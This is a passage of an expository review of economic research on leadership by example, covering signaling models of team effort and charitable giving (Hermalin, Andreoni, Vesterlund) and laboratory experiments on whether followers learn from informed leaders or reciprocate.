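James Andreoni's 2006 model of leadership giving uses the same kind of signal to explain why the gifts that open a campaign are so large and tend to come from rich people. The figures above illustrate the argument if we change the charity's possible qualities to 1 and ½. The leader knows which is true. She values a guaranteed quality of ½ the same as an even chance of 1 or 0, so the amounts stay the same.

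If the quality is ½ and both donors know it, each gives $70. If the leader could tell the follower that the quality was 1 and be believed, the follower would give $210, expecting the leader to do the same. The leader would then give nothing. The charity would have $210 instead of $140, and she would have kept her $70. Like Hermalin's leader, she has a reason to exaggerate because she gains from what the follower adds. Crowding out gives her a second reason, which Hermalin's leader doesn't have, because the follower's larger gift lets her cut back her own.

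So the follower discounts what the leader says and judges the quality by the size of her gift. The leader would give $210 if the quality were 1 and everyone knew it. But a leader who knew the quality was ½ would also give $210 if that made the follower believe it was 1, so only a gift of $270 or more is convincing evidence that the quality is 1.

Giving $270 is little hardship for a leader who knows that the quality is 1. If the follower thought it was ½ and gave only $70, the leader would choose to give $280 to make up part of the difference. By giving $270 at the start, she spends $10 less and the charity gets $450 instead of $350. Like Hermalin's leader, she would still prefer to have proof of the quality, since then she could give $210.

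Information about a public good is itself a public good, and people free ride on those who provide it. Each donor would therefore rather someone else investigated the charity's quality. Suppose an investigation costs $60 and shows that the charity is good. After giving $270, the leader has $300 left, while the follower has $450 left and benefits just as much from the charity. If the investigation shows that the charity is worthless, the leader still loses $60 and the follower loses nothing.

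Andreoni's answer is that wealthy donors provide it. *Informative fundraising* (Krasteva and Saboury, 2018) cites his finding that the rich have stronger incentives to lead a campaign. An investigation costs the same whoever orders it, but it is worth more to someone with more to give. If a charity is either good or worthless, a sole donor with Vesterlund's preferences would pay up to about 14% of her income to learn which. That is $89 on an income of $630 and about $895 on an income of $6,300, so only the richer donor would pay for a $500 investigation.

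Vesterlund reaches a similar conclusion by considering the fundraiser's choice of leader. A good charity raises the most when the leader is the richest donor or the one who cares most about the cause, so it asks that person first. A worthless charity has to do the same, because asking anyone else first would reveal that it is worthless.

Rich donors can afford to find out how good a charity is, but a gift of a given size is weaker evidence of the charity's quality when it comes from a rich donor. Followers need to compare the gift with what the same donor would have given to a mediocre charity.

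### Seed money and matching gifts

In both models, the leader gives a fixed sum up front, which fundraisers call seed money. She could instead offer a matching gift, which is a promise to add a certain amount to every dollar that others give.

Matching works better when everyone knows that the charity is good. Suppose the leader in the example promises 50 cents for each dollar the follower gives. Each dollar from the follower brings the charity $1.50, so she gives $378 and the leader adds $189. The charity receives $567, compared with $420 without the match. The follower can no longer rely on the leader to give alone, because the leader gives only if the follower does.

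Field experiments have often found the opposite, with seed money raising donations and matching doing little. Krasteva and Saboury (2021) offer an explanation in which the charity's choice between the two carries information. In their model, the charity knows its own quality and asks a wealthy leader for either seed money or a matching gift. The leader may then pay to learn the charity's quality before deciding how much to give.

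If the leader is certain to know the charity's quality, the size of her gift reveals it, whether she gives seed money or a matching gift. Every charity then asks for a matching gift, since matching also reduces free riding. If information is costly, though, the leader may not have it, and a good charity can't rely on her to convince the other donors. In the equilibria that fit the field evidence, good charities ask for seed money more often than low-quality ones do, so later donors associate seed money with high quality and matching with low quality.

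Seed money works as a signal of quality because it exposes the charity to more free riding, which a good charity can bear more easily than a bad one. The signal also requires the leader to investigate the charity at least some of the time. If she never did, a bad charity could ask for seed money as safely as a good one.

The explanation requires the leader to investigate sometimes but not always. Krasteva and Saboury also find equilibria in which she always investigates and all charities choose matching, and others in which she never investigates and good and poor charities raise the same amount. Their account predicts that well-known charities will prefer matching gifts, because donors already know what these charities do, and that good new charities will more often seek seed money.

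### A record of honesty in place of extra work

The leaders in these models have only one chance to convince their followers. Hermalin's 2007 article *Leading for the long term* studies repeated leadership. A leader who works with the same followers on many projects can build a record, and the followers can compare what she told them with what happened. Citing this article in particular, Hermalin later wrote that a central finding of research on informed leaders is that a leader would like, if possible, a reputation for always reporting honestly.

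The three-member team from the previous section can illustrate the value of that reputation, though the calculations are again not Hermalin's. Suppose the team takes on one project after another, each equally likely to be worth 6 or 3 per unit of effort, and everyone learns the true value when a project ends. While the followers trust the leader, she announces the value and all three start work together. If they ever catch her lying, they ignore what she says from then on and wait to see how hard she works before they start.

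A trusted leader earns an average of 6.25 per project, compared with 6 if she has to lead by example, so trust is worth 0.25 per project to her. Lying about a bad project would earn her an extra 2. She stays honest if she expects at least eight more projects with the same followers, or more than eight if she values later payoffs less than present ones. If the followers discovered only half of all lies, she would have to expect sixteen.

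The number of further projects needed to keep her honest also depends on what she can do once nobody believes her. If the followers couldn't see her work, they would fall back on their estimate of 4.5, and her average payoff would be 5.75. Losing their trust would then lower her average payoff by 0.5 per project, and four more projects would be enough to keep her honest. If she could convince them only by giving up money, her average payoff would be 5.25, and two more projects would be enough. So the better she is at leading by example, the less she loses if she is caught lying.

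Larger teams make honesty easier to sustain, at least when the value can fall anywhere in a range. In the version from the previous section where everyone enjoys the whole output, if θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the leader is most tempted to lie when θ is ½. By claiming that it is 1, she gets each follower to do another half unit of work, which is worth ¼ to her.

| Followers | Largest gain from one lie | Value of trust per project | Further projects needed |
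|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.67 | 1.9 |

A leader gains more from a lie when she has more followers, but the burden of convincing them by example grows faster than that gain. If θ had no upper limit, no record of honesty would make all her claims believable, because she could always claim to have a project so good that lying about it once would gain her more than she lost in trust.

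Followers don't necessarily benefit from having a leader they can trust, because she no longer supplies the extra unit of effort on good projects. In the three-member team, this lowers each follower's average payoff from 7.25 to 6.25. The threat of lasting distrust is therefore credible. After a lie, the followers would be better off never forgiving her, so she can't count on persuading them to trust her again.

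Trust does help the team if the leader's only other way to convince her followers is to spend money on something nobody wants.

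## 2002 to 2007: the first experiments with informed and uninformed followers

In the models of Hermalin, Vesterlund and Andreoni, followers respond to a leader's contribution because they learn from it what the project is worth. This was hard to test in experiments because a follower who copies the leader may instead be acting out of reciprocity, which means returning a kind act at a cost to oneself, whatever the act reveals.

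Suppose a leader puts $10 into a common fund and a follower then does the same. The follower may have concluded that the leader knows the fund is good. Or he may still doubt it, but contribute because she gave up money partly for his benefit and he doesn't want to take advantage of her. He may also contribute because he dislikes being better off than other people, and he would end up richer than the leader if he kept his money. Whatever his motive, a leader who expects him to copy her has more reason to contribute, so contributions can rise when she goes first.

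A follower who copies the leader only to benefit from what she knows has no reason to do so once he knows the project's value himself, but one who copies her to repay her will continue. An experimenter can therefore separate the two motives by running the same game twice, once with uninformed followers and once with informed ones, and seeing whether going first still makes a difference when followers are informed.

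### An early result in favour of reciprocity

*Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002) tested both devices Hermalin had proposed, leading by example and leader sacrifice. The leader had private information, and the participants played the game repeatedly. In the test of leading by example, the follower saw the leader's effort. In the test of sacrifice, the leader could give up part of her payoff, which either disappeared or went to the follower.

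They concluded that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signaling. When the leader gave up money, the sacrifice was a truthful signal if the money was destroyed, but not if the follower received it.

Hermalin's model does not explain this difference, because in it a sacrifice deters a leader with a bad project equally well whether she gives the money to the follower or wastes it. One possible explanation is reciprocity. A leader with a bad project may also give, hoping that the follower will work harder out of gratitude, and the follower learns nothing about the project from a gift that both types of leader make. Wasting money earns no gratitude, so it doesn't give her the same incentive. If this is right, reciprocity can stop a gift from working as a signal, as well as being mistaken for signaling.

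### Larger contributions when followers can see

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) then tried a much simpler game in *After you*. They paired 144 students at the University of Nottingham and let each student either contribute money to a joint project or keep it. One player in each pair knew what a contribution would return, and the other knew only the odds. In some sessions the experimenters decided whether the uninformed player would see the informed player's choice before making their own, and in others the pair voted on it. When pairs voted, the uninformed player saw the informed player's choice first in 81% of cases.

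When the experimenters imposed the order of moves, contributions were about 50% larger if the players moved in sequence than if they moved simultaneously. In the sessions where players voted on the order, contributions were more than twice as large in sequence. The second figure probably exaggerates the effect of seeing the leader's choice, because the pairs who moved simultaneously had always disagreed about the order. The informed players in those pairs contributed only 69% of the time when doing so would have raised their own earnings, compared with 98% when the experimenters had imposed simultaneous moves.

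None of the followers in this study had the leader's information, so the increase could have come from reciprocity as easily as from learning. Telling the two apart required a comparison in which the followers knew as much as the leader.

### The game with three possible values

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, supplied that comparison. Their game has a leader and a follower, each with one unit of money. A player either contributes the unit (x = 1) or keeps it (x = 0), and ends up with

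1 − x + m × (total contributions).

Here m is the value of the project, the return to each of the two players from each contribution. It is 0, 0.75 or 1.5 with equal probability. One unit was 40 pence in the experiment, so a contribution cost 40 pence and paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence. The table lists earnings in pence, with the leader's first.

| Value (m) | Both contribute | Only the leader contributes | Only the follower contributes | Neither contributes |
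|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 40 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| 0.75 | 60 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 40 |
| 1.5 | 120 / 120 | 60 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 40 / 40 |

A contribution benefits the pair if 2m is more than 1, and benefits the contributor if m is more than 1. When m is 0, it benefits neither the pair nor the contributor, and when m is 1.5, it benefits both. When m is 0.75, it benefits the pair but not the contributor. Each player then earns 60 pence if both contribute and 40 if neither does, but each can earn 10 pence more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

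The experimenters ran four treatments. The follower either knew m (full information) or knew only the odds (asymmetric information), and he either saw the leader's choice before making his own (sequential) or did not (simultaneous). The leader always knew m and entered her choice first, even in the simultaneous treatments, so the treatments differed only in what the follower knew when he chose.

Each treatment had four sessions of 12 students, 192 students in all, and nobody took part in more than one session. The computer assigned each student the role of leader or follower for the whole session. They played 18 rounds with changing, anonymous partners, never meeting the same person twice in a row or more than three times. A leader therefore couldn't build a reputation or count on the same follower to repay her generosity in the next round. After every round, both players learned the value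 of m and what the other had done.

The experimenters drew the values of m at random beforehand and used the same sequence in every session. Of the 108 games in each session, 34 had m = 0, 39 had m = 0.75 and 35 had m = 1.5.

### Why the leader should contribute at 0.75

If both players know m and care only about their own earnings, they contribute when m is 1.5 and at no other value. The order of moves makes no difference. When m is 0.75, the follower would keep his money even after seeing the leader contribute, so the leader gains nothing by going first.

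If only the leader knows m and the follower can't see what she does, his best estimate of m is 0.75, the average of the three values. He expects to get back 30 pence for each 40 he contributes, so he keeps his money. The leader contributes only when m is 1.5. The pair does worse than if both knew m, because the follower doesn't contribute when m is 1.5.

The prediction changes when the follower can see her choice, and it takes four steps to work out:

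1. A leader who knows that m is 0 never contributes, because she would lose 40 pence and a contribution from the follower would be worth nothing to her.
2. A follower who sees her keep her money must therefore allow for the possibility that m is 0. Whatever he supposes leaders do at the other two values, his estimate can't be higher than 0.75, so he keeps his money as well.
3. A leader who knows that m is 1.5 can then expect only 40 pence if she holds back, and at least 60 if she contributes. So she contributes.
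4. A contribution is now good news. Even if leaders always contribute at 0.75 too, the average value after a contribution is 1.125, halfway between 0.75 and 1.5. The follower expects 45 pence back for his 40, so he contributes.

That leaves the leader who knows that m is 0.75. If she contributes, the follower copies her and she gets 60 pence. If she keeps her money, so does he, and she gets 40. She would lose 10 pence by contributing alone, so she contributes only because he will copy her. He copies her only because he can't tell whether m is 0.75 or 1.5, so a coarse signal does more good here than a precise one would.

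These steps lead to only one equilibrium. Unlike the leader of Hermalin's team, this leader has just two options and chooses each at some value of m, so the follower can always use Bayes' rule.

The prediction also depends on the possible values of m. In 2005, Potters and colleagues showed that the values above one half must average at least 1 for the players to contribute whenever doing so benefits the pair. With 1.5 as the highest value, the theory predicts that the follower will copy every contribution, though he expects to gain only 5 pence by doing so. If the highest value were 1.1, the average would be 0.925, and a follower who copied every contribution would lose money on average. In equilibrium, a leader who knew that m was 0.75 would then contribute 40% of the time, and the follower would copy one contribution in three.

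The next table compares the predicted number of contributions in a session, out of a possible 216, with the average that the experimenters observed.

| Treatment | Who should contribute | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, simultaneous | Both at 1.5 | 70 | 86.50 |
| Full information, sequential | Both at 1.5 | 70 | 80.75 |
| Asymmetric information, simultaneous | Only the leader, at 1.5 | 35 | 76.75 |
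| Asymmetric information, sequential | Both at 0.75 and 1.5 | 148 | 117.25 |

### What happened when only the leader knew

Under asymmetric information, contributions rose from 76.75 to 117.25 per session when followers could see the leader's choice. Each of the four sequential sessions had a larger total than any of the four simultaneous ones. If the order of moves made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 70, which is the strongest result this kind of test can give with so few sessions.

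Being seen by the follower changed the leaders' behaviour almost only at 0.75, the value where the theory predicts a change. At that value, leaders contributed 15% of the time when the follower couldn't see them and 75% of the time when he could. They almost never contributed at 0 and almost always did at 1.5, whether or not he could see them.

Leaders were right to expect followers to copy them. Followers contributed 80.6% of the time when the leader contributed and 7.8% of the time when she did not, so her contribution raised the chance that the follower would contribute by 72.8 percentage points. When the return was 0.75, contributing cost the leader a net 10 pence, and the follower's contribution was worth 30 pence to her. She therefore needed to raise the chance that he would contribute by at least 33.3 percentage points to avoid a loss. With the actual increase of 72.8 points, she gained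 about 12 pence on average.

Followers also gained by copying the leader. When the leader contributed, followers who contributed earned 91.0 pence on average, compared with 85.9 for those who kept their money. This difference is close to the predicted 5 pence. When the leader kept her money, followers who did the same had 40 pence, while those who contributed averaged 12.9.

Both players earned more when followers could see the leader's choice. Leaders' average earnings for the session rose from £10.10 to £11.70, and followers' rose from £10.40 to £12.30. Together, they earned 91% of the maximum possible, up from 78%.

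The increase was still much smaller than the theory predicts, about 40 contributions per session instead of 113. More than half of the gap came from the simultaneous treatment, where followers should never have contributed but did so about a third of the time. Each of these contributions cost the follower 10 pence on average and earned the leader 30. The rest of the gap came from the sequential treatment, mostly because at 0.75 leaders kept their money a quarter of the time and followers then usually did the same. Followers also failed to copy about a fifth of the contributions that leaders did make.

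The leaders who held back may not have recognized or trusted the advantage of contributing at 0.75. In the 2005 sessions with a vote, at least five of the 24 informed players contributed only at 1.5, whether or not the follower could see them.

Most of the other participants needed no practice. In the first round of the 2007 experiment, leaders who faced a value of 0.75 already contributed 75% of the time, and followers copied 69% of contributions. Leaders also didn't need to see a follower copy them before they would contribute. Potters and colleagues found that, the first time leaders faced a value of 0.75, those who had already seen a follower copy a contribution contributed 62.5% of the time, and those who hadn't contributed 75% of the time.

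This is unusual for signaling experiments. In a 1997 experiment on firms that set prices to deter competitors, Cooper, Garvin and Kagel found that first movers initially ignored how their choices would affect second movers, who in turn ignored what those choices revealed. Participants reached the equilibrium only after many rounds.

### What happened when both players knew

With full information, the order of moves had no significant effect on total contributions. They averaged 86.50 per session when the players chose simultaneously and 80.75 when the follower could see the leader's choice. The players' combined earnings didn't change significantly either.

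When m was 0 or 1.5, nearly everyone did what was best for themselves and for the pair. The comparison therefore depends on what people did at 0.75:

| At m = 0.75 | Leaders, simultaneous | Leaders, sequential | Followers, simultaneous | Followers, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows m | 15% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Both know m | 16% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

When followers couldn't see the leader's choice, people contributed at almost the same rates whether or not the follower knew the value. Large differences appeared only in the sequential treatments, where followers saw the leader's choice before making their own.

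Some followers did repay the leader. When the value was 0.75 and she contributed, a third of them also contributed, although they knew it would cost them 10 pence. When she kept her money, none of them contributed. Clark and Sefton had found much the same in 2001 in a similar game with a value of 0.8, where 37% of followers contributed if the leader had and 3% if she had not.

A third is the rate at which a leader who cares about her average earnings neither gains nor loses by contributing. She gives up 40 pence and gets 30 back from her own contribution, a loss of 10 pence. She also has a one in three chance of receiving 30 pence from the follower's contribution, which is worth 10 pence on average. If half of the followers had contributed in return, she would have gained 5 pence on average, and leaders would have had a reason to contribute even without private information.

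Potters and colleagues show how a dislike of inequality could have produced that outcome. At 0.75, a follower who keeps his money after the leader has contributed ends up with 70 pence and the leader with 30. If he copies her, they have 60 each. He will copy her if each penny he is ahead bothers him at least as much as losing a quarter of a penny. When the players move simultaneously, both will contribute only if both feel this way and each expects the other to contribute. When the leader goes first, only the follower's feelings matter, because even a selfish leader will contribute if she expects him to match her. Going first would therefore help fully informed pairs if enough followers disliked being ahead this much.

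When followers could see the leader's choice, their rate of contribution fell from 27% to 9%. A follower who can't see what the leader has done may contribute in the hope that she has contributed too. Followers who could see usually learned that the leader had kept her money, so they had nothing to repay. Leaders contributed 27% of the time and followers copied a third of those contributions, which accounts for the 9%.

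Followers sometimes punished leaders as well. In the four sequential sessions, ten leaders kept their money when both players knew that m was 1.5. Four of their followers then kept theirs too, earning 40 pence instead of 60. Potters and colleagues suggest that these followers preferred equal earnings of 40 pence to earning 60 while the leader earned 100.

### Does the comparison isolate signaling?

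An uninformed follower who learned nothing from the leader's choice would still expect a value of 0.75. If he copied her only to repay her, he should do so about as often as followers who knew the value was 0.75, and they copied a third of the time. Uninformed followers instead copied 80.6% of contributions. Reciprocity at the rate seen under full information would only have let a leader break even at 0.75, so it can't easily explain why three-quarters of leaders contributed. The difference between the treatments is therefore good evidence that followers were learning from the leader and that leaders expected them to.

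Reciprocity may still have played a part when only the leader knew the value. An uninformed follower who copies a contribution gives up a certain 40 pence for an even chance of 30 or 60. A cautious person might refuse that gamble for an expected gain of 5 pence, but some goodwill towards the leader could change his mind. However, an uninformed follower also has less reason to be grateful, because the value may be 1.5 and the leader may have contributed because it was best for her. In the experiment, going first raised contributions only when the leader had private information, but this result can't show how well the signal would have worked among people who felt no goodwill.

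The experiment also has only four independent observations per treatment, because people in the same session affect each other's later choices and the statistical tests therefore treat each session as a single observation. The tests could have missed a modest effect of going first under full information, although the average moved in the opposite direction. The asymmetric-information half of the experiment took some of its data from the 2005 study, so it was not a new confirmation of that study's result.

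In this game, as in Hermalin's team, a pair moving in sequence should earn more when only the leader knows the value than when both do, because an uninformed follower is willing to contribute at 0.75. The results gave this prediction little support. Contributions were higher under asymmetric information, but earnings were not significantly different. Keeping followers uninformed produced more contributions at 0.75, but some followers then kept their money at 1.5, which informed followers rarely did. These missing contributions help to explain the result, because each one lowered the pair's earnings by 80 pence, while each extra contribution at 0.75 added only 20.

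### Why two experiments on the same theory disagreed

Potters and colleagues acknowledged that their game was unusually favourable to signaling. They gave three likely reasons why signaling succeeded: the game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium gives the pair the most it can earn, and both players earn the same amount. Meidinger and Villeval had used a more complicated game with several equilibria, none of which was efficient or gave the leader and the follower equal payoffs.

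When a game has several equilibria, a follower has to guess which one the leader has in mind before he can interpret what she does. But people may not find the equilibrium even when there is only one. Potters and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz on markets with dishonest sellers, where participants hardly moved towards the single equilibrium.

When an equilibrium is efficient, following the theory is also best for the pair. Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010), in *Experiments on the Emergence of Leadership in Teams*, object that the 2007 experiment covered only this case. Their later experiment, which also removed private information as a control, included a case in which following the theory was not best for the pair. The objection is fair for the 2007 treatments with asymmetric information, but under full information the two conflicted at 0.75, and most people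 put their own earnings first.

Equal payoffs make it harder to tell learning from fairness. In the three-member example of Hermalin's model, the leader of a good project works harder than her followers and ends up with less. A follower who acted only on what he had learned would work 2 units, while one who also wanted to be fair to her would work more, so an experimenter could tell them apart. When the only choices are to contribute or not, a follower who has learned that the project is good and a follower who wants to repay the leader both contribute. A game with more choices makes reciprocity easier to detect, but also more likely to disturb the equilibrium.

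Potters and colleagues also note that the way Meidinger and Villeval repeated their game probably left more room for reciprocity than random re-pairing did. They consider their own design closer to Hermalin's model, in which the team works together once, and Meidinger and Villeval's closer to settings where people deal with each other repeatedly.

Because the two games differ in all these respects at once, nobody can tell from these experiments which difference caused the opposite conclusions. Potters and colleagues called for experiments that systematically vary the number of equilibria, their efficiency and the division of earnings.

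## 2007 to 2023: vaguer signals, outside rewards and informed followers

The leader in Hermalin's 1998 model can choose any level of effort, so her followers can infer the project's exact value from her choice. Nobody offers to pay her for doing something else, and her followers have no other information about the project's value. Later theorists changed each of these features and found that a group can gain when followers learn less from the leader's act, when she gives up a larger reward to act, or when followers have poorer information of their own.

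### When followers learn only that the project is worth joining

Komai and colleagues studied a leader who can only join the project or stay out, so her choice reveals only part of what she knows. Many public acts are like this. *Leading the Ignorant* (Komai, 2007) points out that a person who endorses a charity shows that she thinks well of it, but donors can't tell from the endorsement exactly how much good their money will do.

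Grossman, Komai and Benie, in *Are Claims Of Transparency All They Are Cracked Up To Be?*, turned the model into a three-person game whose payoffs show why such vagueness can help. The project's value is equally likely to be low, average or high. Only the leader knows which, and the two followers see whether she invests before they choose. When the value is low, anyone who invests gets nothing, and each player has 10 if nobody invests. The table shows what a player gets in the other two cases.

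| How many of the others invest | Average value: invest / hold back | High value: invest / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 / 15 | 20 / 17 |
| One | 9 / 12 | 13 / 14 |
| Neither | 5 / 10 | 7 / 10 |

When the value is average, each of the three gets 13 if all invest and 10 if all hold back. But each does better by holding back, whatever the others do. Followers who knew the value was average would therefore free ride, and the leader, expecting this, would hold back too.

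Now suppose the followers know only that the leader invests when the value is average or high. A follower who expects the other follower to invest gets 16.5 on average by investing and 16 by holding back, so he invests. The leader then gets 13 by investing in an average project and 10 by holding back, so she invests too. She still stays out of a low-value project, which would leave her with nothing. Each player averages about 14.3 over the three values, compared with 13.3 if everyone knew the value and invested only when it was high. For the same reason, leaders in the Nottingham experiment contributed when the return was 0.75.

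In Hermalin's 1998 model, the team gains only because the leader works harder, whereas here the gain comes from followers who do more than they would if they knew the truth. Komai and colleagues find that, leaving aside degenerate equilibria, the group then does as well as it can, even though every member has a reason to free ride. Hermalin's team never does that well in the equilibrium where the leader works just hard enough to be believed.

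The result depends on how often a leader who invests has a high-value project. With these payoffs, a follower expects to gain from copying only if this happens more than 40% of the time. If average projects were twice as common as high-value ones, a follower would expect about 15.3 from investing and 15.7 from holding back, so would no longer copy every investment.

It also depends on the leader being unable to prove that a project's value is high. If leaders with high-value projects showed their followers proof, a leader who invested without showing any would reveal that her project was only average, and her followers would hold back. A leader with a high-value project has no reason to withhold proof to protect leaders with average ones. She may prefer to show it, because followers who know that the value is high will invest if they think there is more than a 25% chance that the other follower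 will, while followers who are unsure whether it is high or average need that chance to be above 80%.

Hermalin later described an exception, in which a leader has proof but can hide bad news without making her followers too pessimistic. She can either show the facts or give an inspiring speech, and some followers respond to inspiration as well as to facts. For example, suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, followers work as hard as the value they expect, and a speech makes half of them add 0.4 to their estimate. She does better to give the speech whenever the value is below 0.4, so the other half infer from a speech that the value is 0.2 on average. If her speech added only 0.2, she would hide only values below 0.2, and they would infer an average of 0.1. So when a leader gives a speech, even followers who don't respond to inspiration work harder if she is more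 inspiring, because her decision to hide the facts is a weaker sign of a low value.

### How choosy the leader has to be

In Komai's 2007 article, followers decide how much to give but see only whether the leader endorses the project. In a numerical example, the project's value can be anything from 0 to 1, and a follower who knows it gives nothing unless it is above 0.8. If the leader endorses every project worth more than 0.76, followers who see an endorsement expect a value of 0.88 on average and give about 0.11 each. Projects worth between 0.76 and 0.88 therefore receive more than they would if followers knew their value, and those worth more than 0.88 receive less.

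Across all possible values, a follower gives 0.0273 on average, slightly more than the 0.0269 he would give if he knew the value. This gain becomes a loss if the leader endorses too many projects. If she endorsed every project worth more than 0.7, he would give only 0.0221 on average by the same formula. In the article, she stays selective because endorsing a project that turns out to be worth less than 0.8 would harm her reputation.

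Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, call the general requirement a credibility condition and find that it is more likely to fail in a large organisation. A simple example, not from their article, shows why. Suppose a contribution costs 0.55 and returns the project's value to every group member, and this value is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

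In a group of four, a leader who expects the others to copy her gets the return on four contributions, so she contributes whenever the value is above about 0.14. The average value above that point is 0.57, which is enough to make a follower's own contribution worthwhile. In a group of ten, she contributes whenever the value is above 0.055. The average is then only 0.53, and followers who always copied her would lose money on their own contributions. All ten still gain from any project above 0.055 if everyone contributes. But each follower compares the cost of his own contribution only with what that contribution brings him, and the leader of a large group will accept projects where that return is too low to cover the cost.

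When credibility fails in Komai and Stegeman's model, followers ignore the leader and the group does very badly. They suggest two remedies:

- **A leader for whom joining is costly.** If a contribution costs the leader of the ten 1.1 instead of 0.55, she contributes only when the value is above 0.11. The average above that point is 0.555, so the followers can safely copy her.
- **Several leaders.** If two informed leaders each have four followers, each leader's act brings in only five contributions, so she too waits for a value above 0.11.

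Both remedies make the group miss some worthwhile projects worth less than 0.11. Komai (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Leadership*, had found that having several leaders has the same limit, since it can restore credibility but can't produce the best possible outcome. The dissertation also concludes that the most cooperative member is not always the best leader, and a group should sometimes promote someone lazier or busier. Hattori and Yamada likewise recommend a leader whose time is more valuable, for teams in which one member's effort makes another's more productive.

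Komai and Stegeman's leader also solves a coordination problem. In the three-person game, players may fail to invest even when they all know that the value is high, because anyone who expects the others to hold back does better to hold back too. A leader who has invested gets less than 10 unless somebody follows her, so her followers can infer that she expects them to. A credible leader can therefore overcome both free riding and coordination failure, although the three-person game shows that this can be fragile. Withholding information from followers stops them from free riding on an average project, but it also means that each needs to be much surer that the others will follow.

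All of this assumes that the leader wants roughly what her followers want. Komai's article suggests the Iraq war as a case where this assumption failed, arguing that an uninformed American public followed its leader into a war it would have avoided if fully informed.

An observer who sees a leader join a project therefore needs to know the worst project she would have joined. That depends on what she gives up by joining and how many people she expects to follow her. The observer also needs to know how common such mediocre projects are compared with excellent ones, and whether a leader with an excellent project could have proved that it was excellent.

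### When the leader gives up a reward

Someone may be willing to pay a leader to spend time on other work. In *The Provision of High-powered Incentives under Multitasking*, Daido and Murooka (2022) consider an employee with two tasks, only one of which her employer can measure and reward. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had argued in 1991 that employers should be cautious with bonuses in such jobs, because a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the other. Daido and Murooka find a case for using strong bonuses in these jobs.

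One of their examples is a salesperson who can either sell or spend her time on community events in her sales territory. Only she knows whether the events would help the company or she simply enjoys the parties, and even worthwhile events need the company's support to succeed. She is the leader, and the follower is whoever decides whether to give that support. The model treats the follower as separate from the employer who sets her pay.

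In the simplest version of their model, she must choose one task or the other. The following numbers are an illustration of it:

- If she sells, she has an even chance of making a sale worth 20 to her employer, and a sale earns her a bonus.
- The value of the events is 2 or 4, with equal odds. She learns which after accepting the job.
- Her own work on the events is worth that value to her, and the follower's support is worth twice as much again.
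- Support costs the follower 3.5 and brings him the value of the events, so he gives it only if he is sufficiently sure that the value is 4.

If everyone knew the value, the follower would give his support when it was 4, whatever the leader did. Working on the events would bring her only the benefit of her own work, which is at most 4. A bonus of 8 from the employer, which she has an even chance of earning, would therefore always be enough to keep her selling.

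When only she knows the value, working on the events may also win the follower's support. If he takes it as proof that the value is 4, it brings her 6 when the value is really 2, and 12 when it is 4. Whether he is right to take it as proof depends on the bonus she gives up:

| Bonus for a sale | Expected bonus if she sells | What events bring her if value is 2 | What events bring her if value is 4 | When she works on events |
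|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 12 | at either value |
| 14 | 7 | 6 | 12 | only when it is 4 |
| 26 | 13 | 6 | 12 | never |

The follower learns the value if the bonus is between 12 and 24. In general, the expected bonus must be at least what a leader with worthless or mediocre events would gain by fooling the follower, and no more than what a leader with good events gains by convincing him. Daido and Murooka assume that the employer chooses the lowest bonus that works. Here that is 12, which is 1.5 times the highest bonus she would offer if everyone knew the value.

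A high bonus needn't be expensive for the employer, because she can lower the leader's fixed pay. Suppose the leader could earn 9 elsewhere, and that her work on the events and the follower's support are each worth the value of the events to the employer. With a bonus of 12, the leader accepts the job for no fixed pay, and the employer makes 6 on average. If the employer paid the leader to sell regardless of the events' value, the employer would offer a bonus of 8 and fixed pay of 5, and make only 1. Paying the leader to work on the events regardless of their value would lose the employer 3, because the follower would learn nothing and would not help.

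The signal still works only if the follower believes it. For any bonus of 8 or more, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader always sells, because the follower would not change his mind if he saw her working on the events. Cho and Kreps's test rules out this equilibrium when the bonus is strictly between 12 and 24.

Daido and Murooka also show that the bonus can exceed everything the employer earns from a sale. If a sale in this example were worth only 10 and the leader could earn 4 elsewhere, the best bonus would still be 12. But she would have to pay 5 to take the job, and in the two-task version a bonus larger than the value of the sale always requires such a payment. Few employers could recruit on those terms, so the more modest result, that a larger reward for one task can make unpaid work on another more convincing, is probably more useful.

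The leader must have had a real chance of earning the reward. A poor salesperson with a one in five chance of making a sale gives up only 2.4 when she forgoes a bonus of 12, so she would work on the events even if they were no good. So would someone who loves parties. If her own work on the events were worth three times as much to her, she would gain 10 by choosing them even when their value was 2. To interpret a leader's choice, an observer would need to know the size of the bonus, her chance of earning it and how much she enjoys the alternative.

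### When followers have information of their own

In most of these models, followers start out knowing only how likely each possibility is. In *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, Kyriazis and Lou (2023) give each follower his own estimate as well. They find that accurate estimates can make it harder for the leader to persuade followers to join her, and may even lead her to make the wrong choice herself.

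Their model is about coordination and leaves out free riding. A leader and at least two followers each decide whether to act. Anyone who doesn't act gets 0, whatever the others do. Anyone who acts gets

θ + (share of the others who act) − 1,

where θ is the value of the project and can be negative. If everybody acts, each gets θ, so they all want to act together whenever θ is above zero. The leader knows θ and goes first. Each follower then sees what she did, but he can't see the other followers' estimates. One of Kyriazis and Lou's examples is a country that adopts an environmentally friendly policy in the hope that others will do the same.

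Suppose there are two followers, θ is 0.2, and the leader has acted. A follower who joins gains 0.2 if the other follower joins too and loses 0.3 otherwise. So a follower who knows θ will join only if he thinks the other is more than 60% likely to join.

The next table describes a follower whose estimate is 0.2. He assumes that the leader acts whenever θ is above zero, and fears that the other follower will join only with an estimate above 0.2. The typical error is the standard deviation of each follower's estimate.

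| | Typical error 0.5 | Typical error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value he expects before the leader acts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value he expects after she acts | 0.48 | 0.2 |
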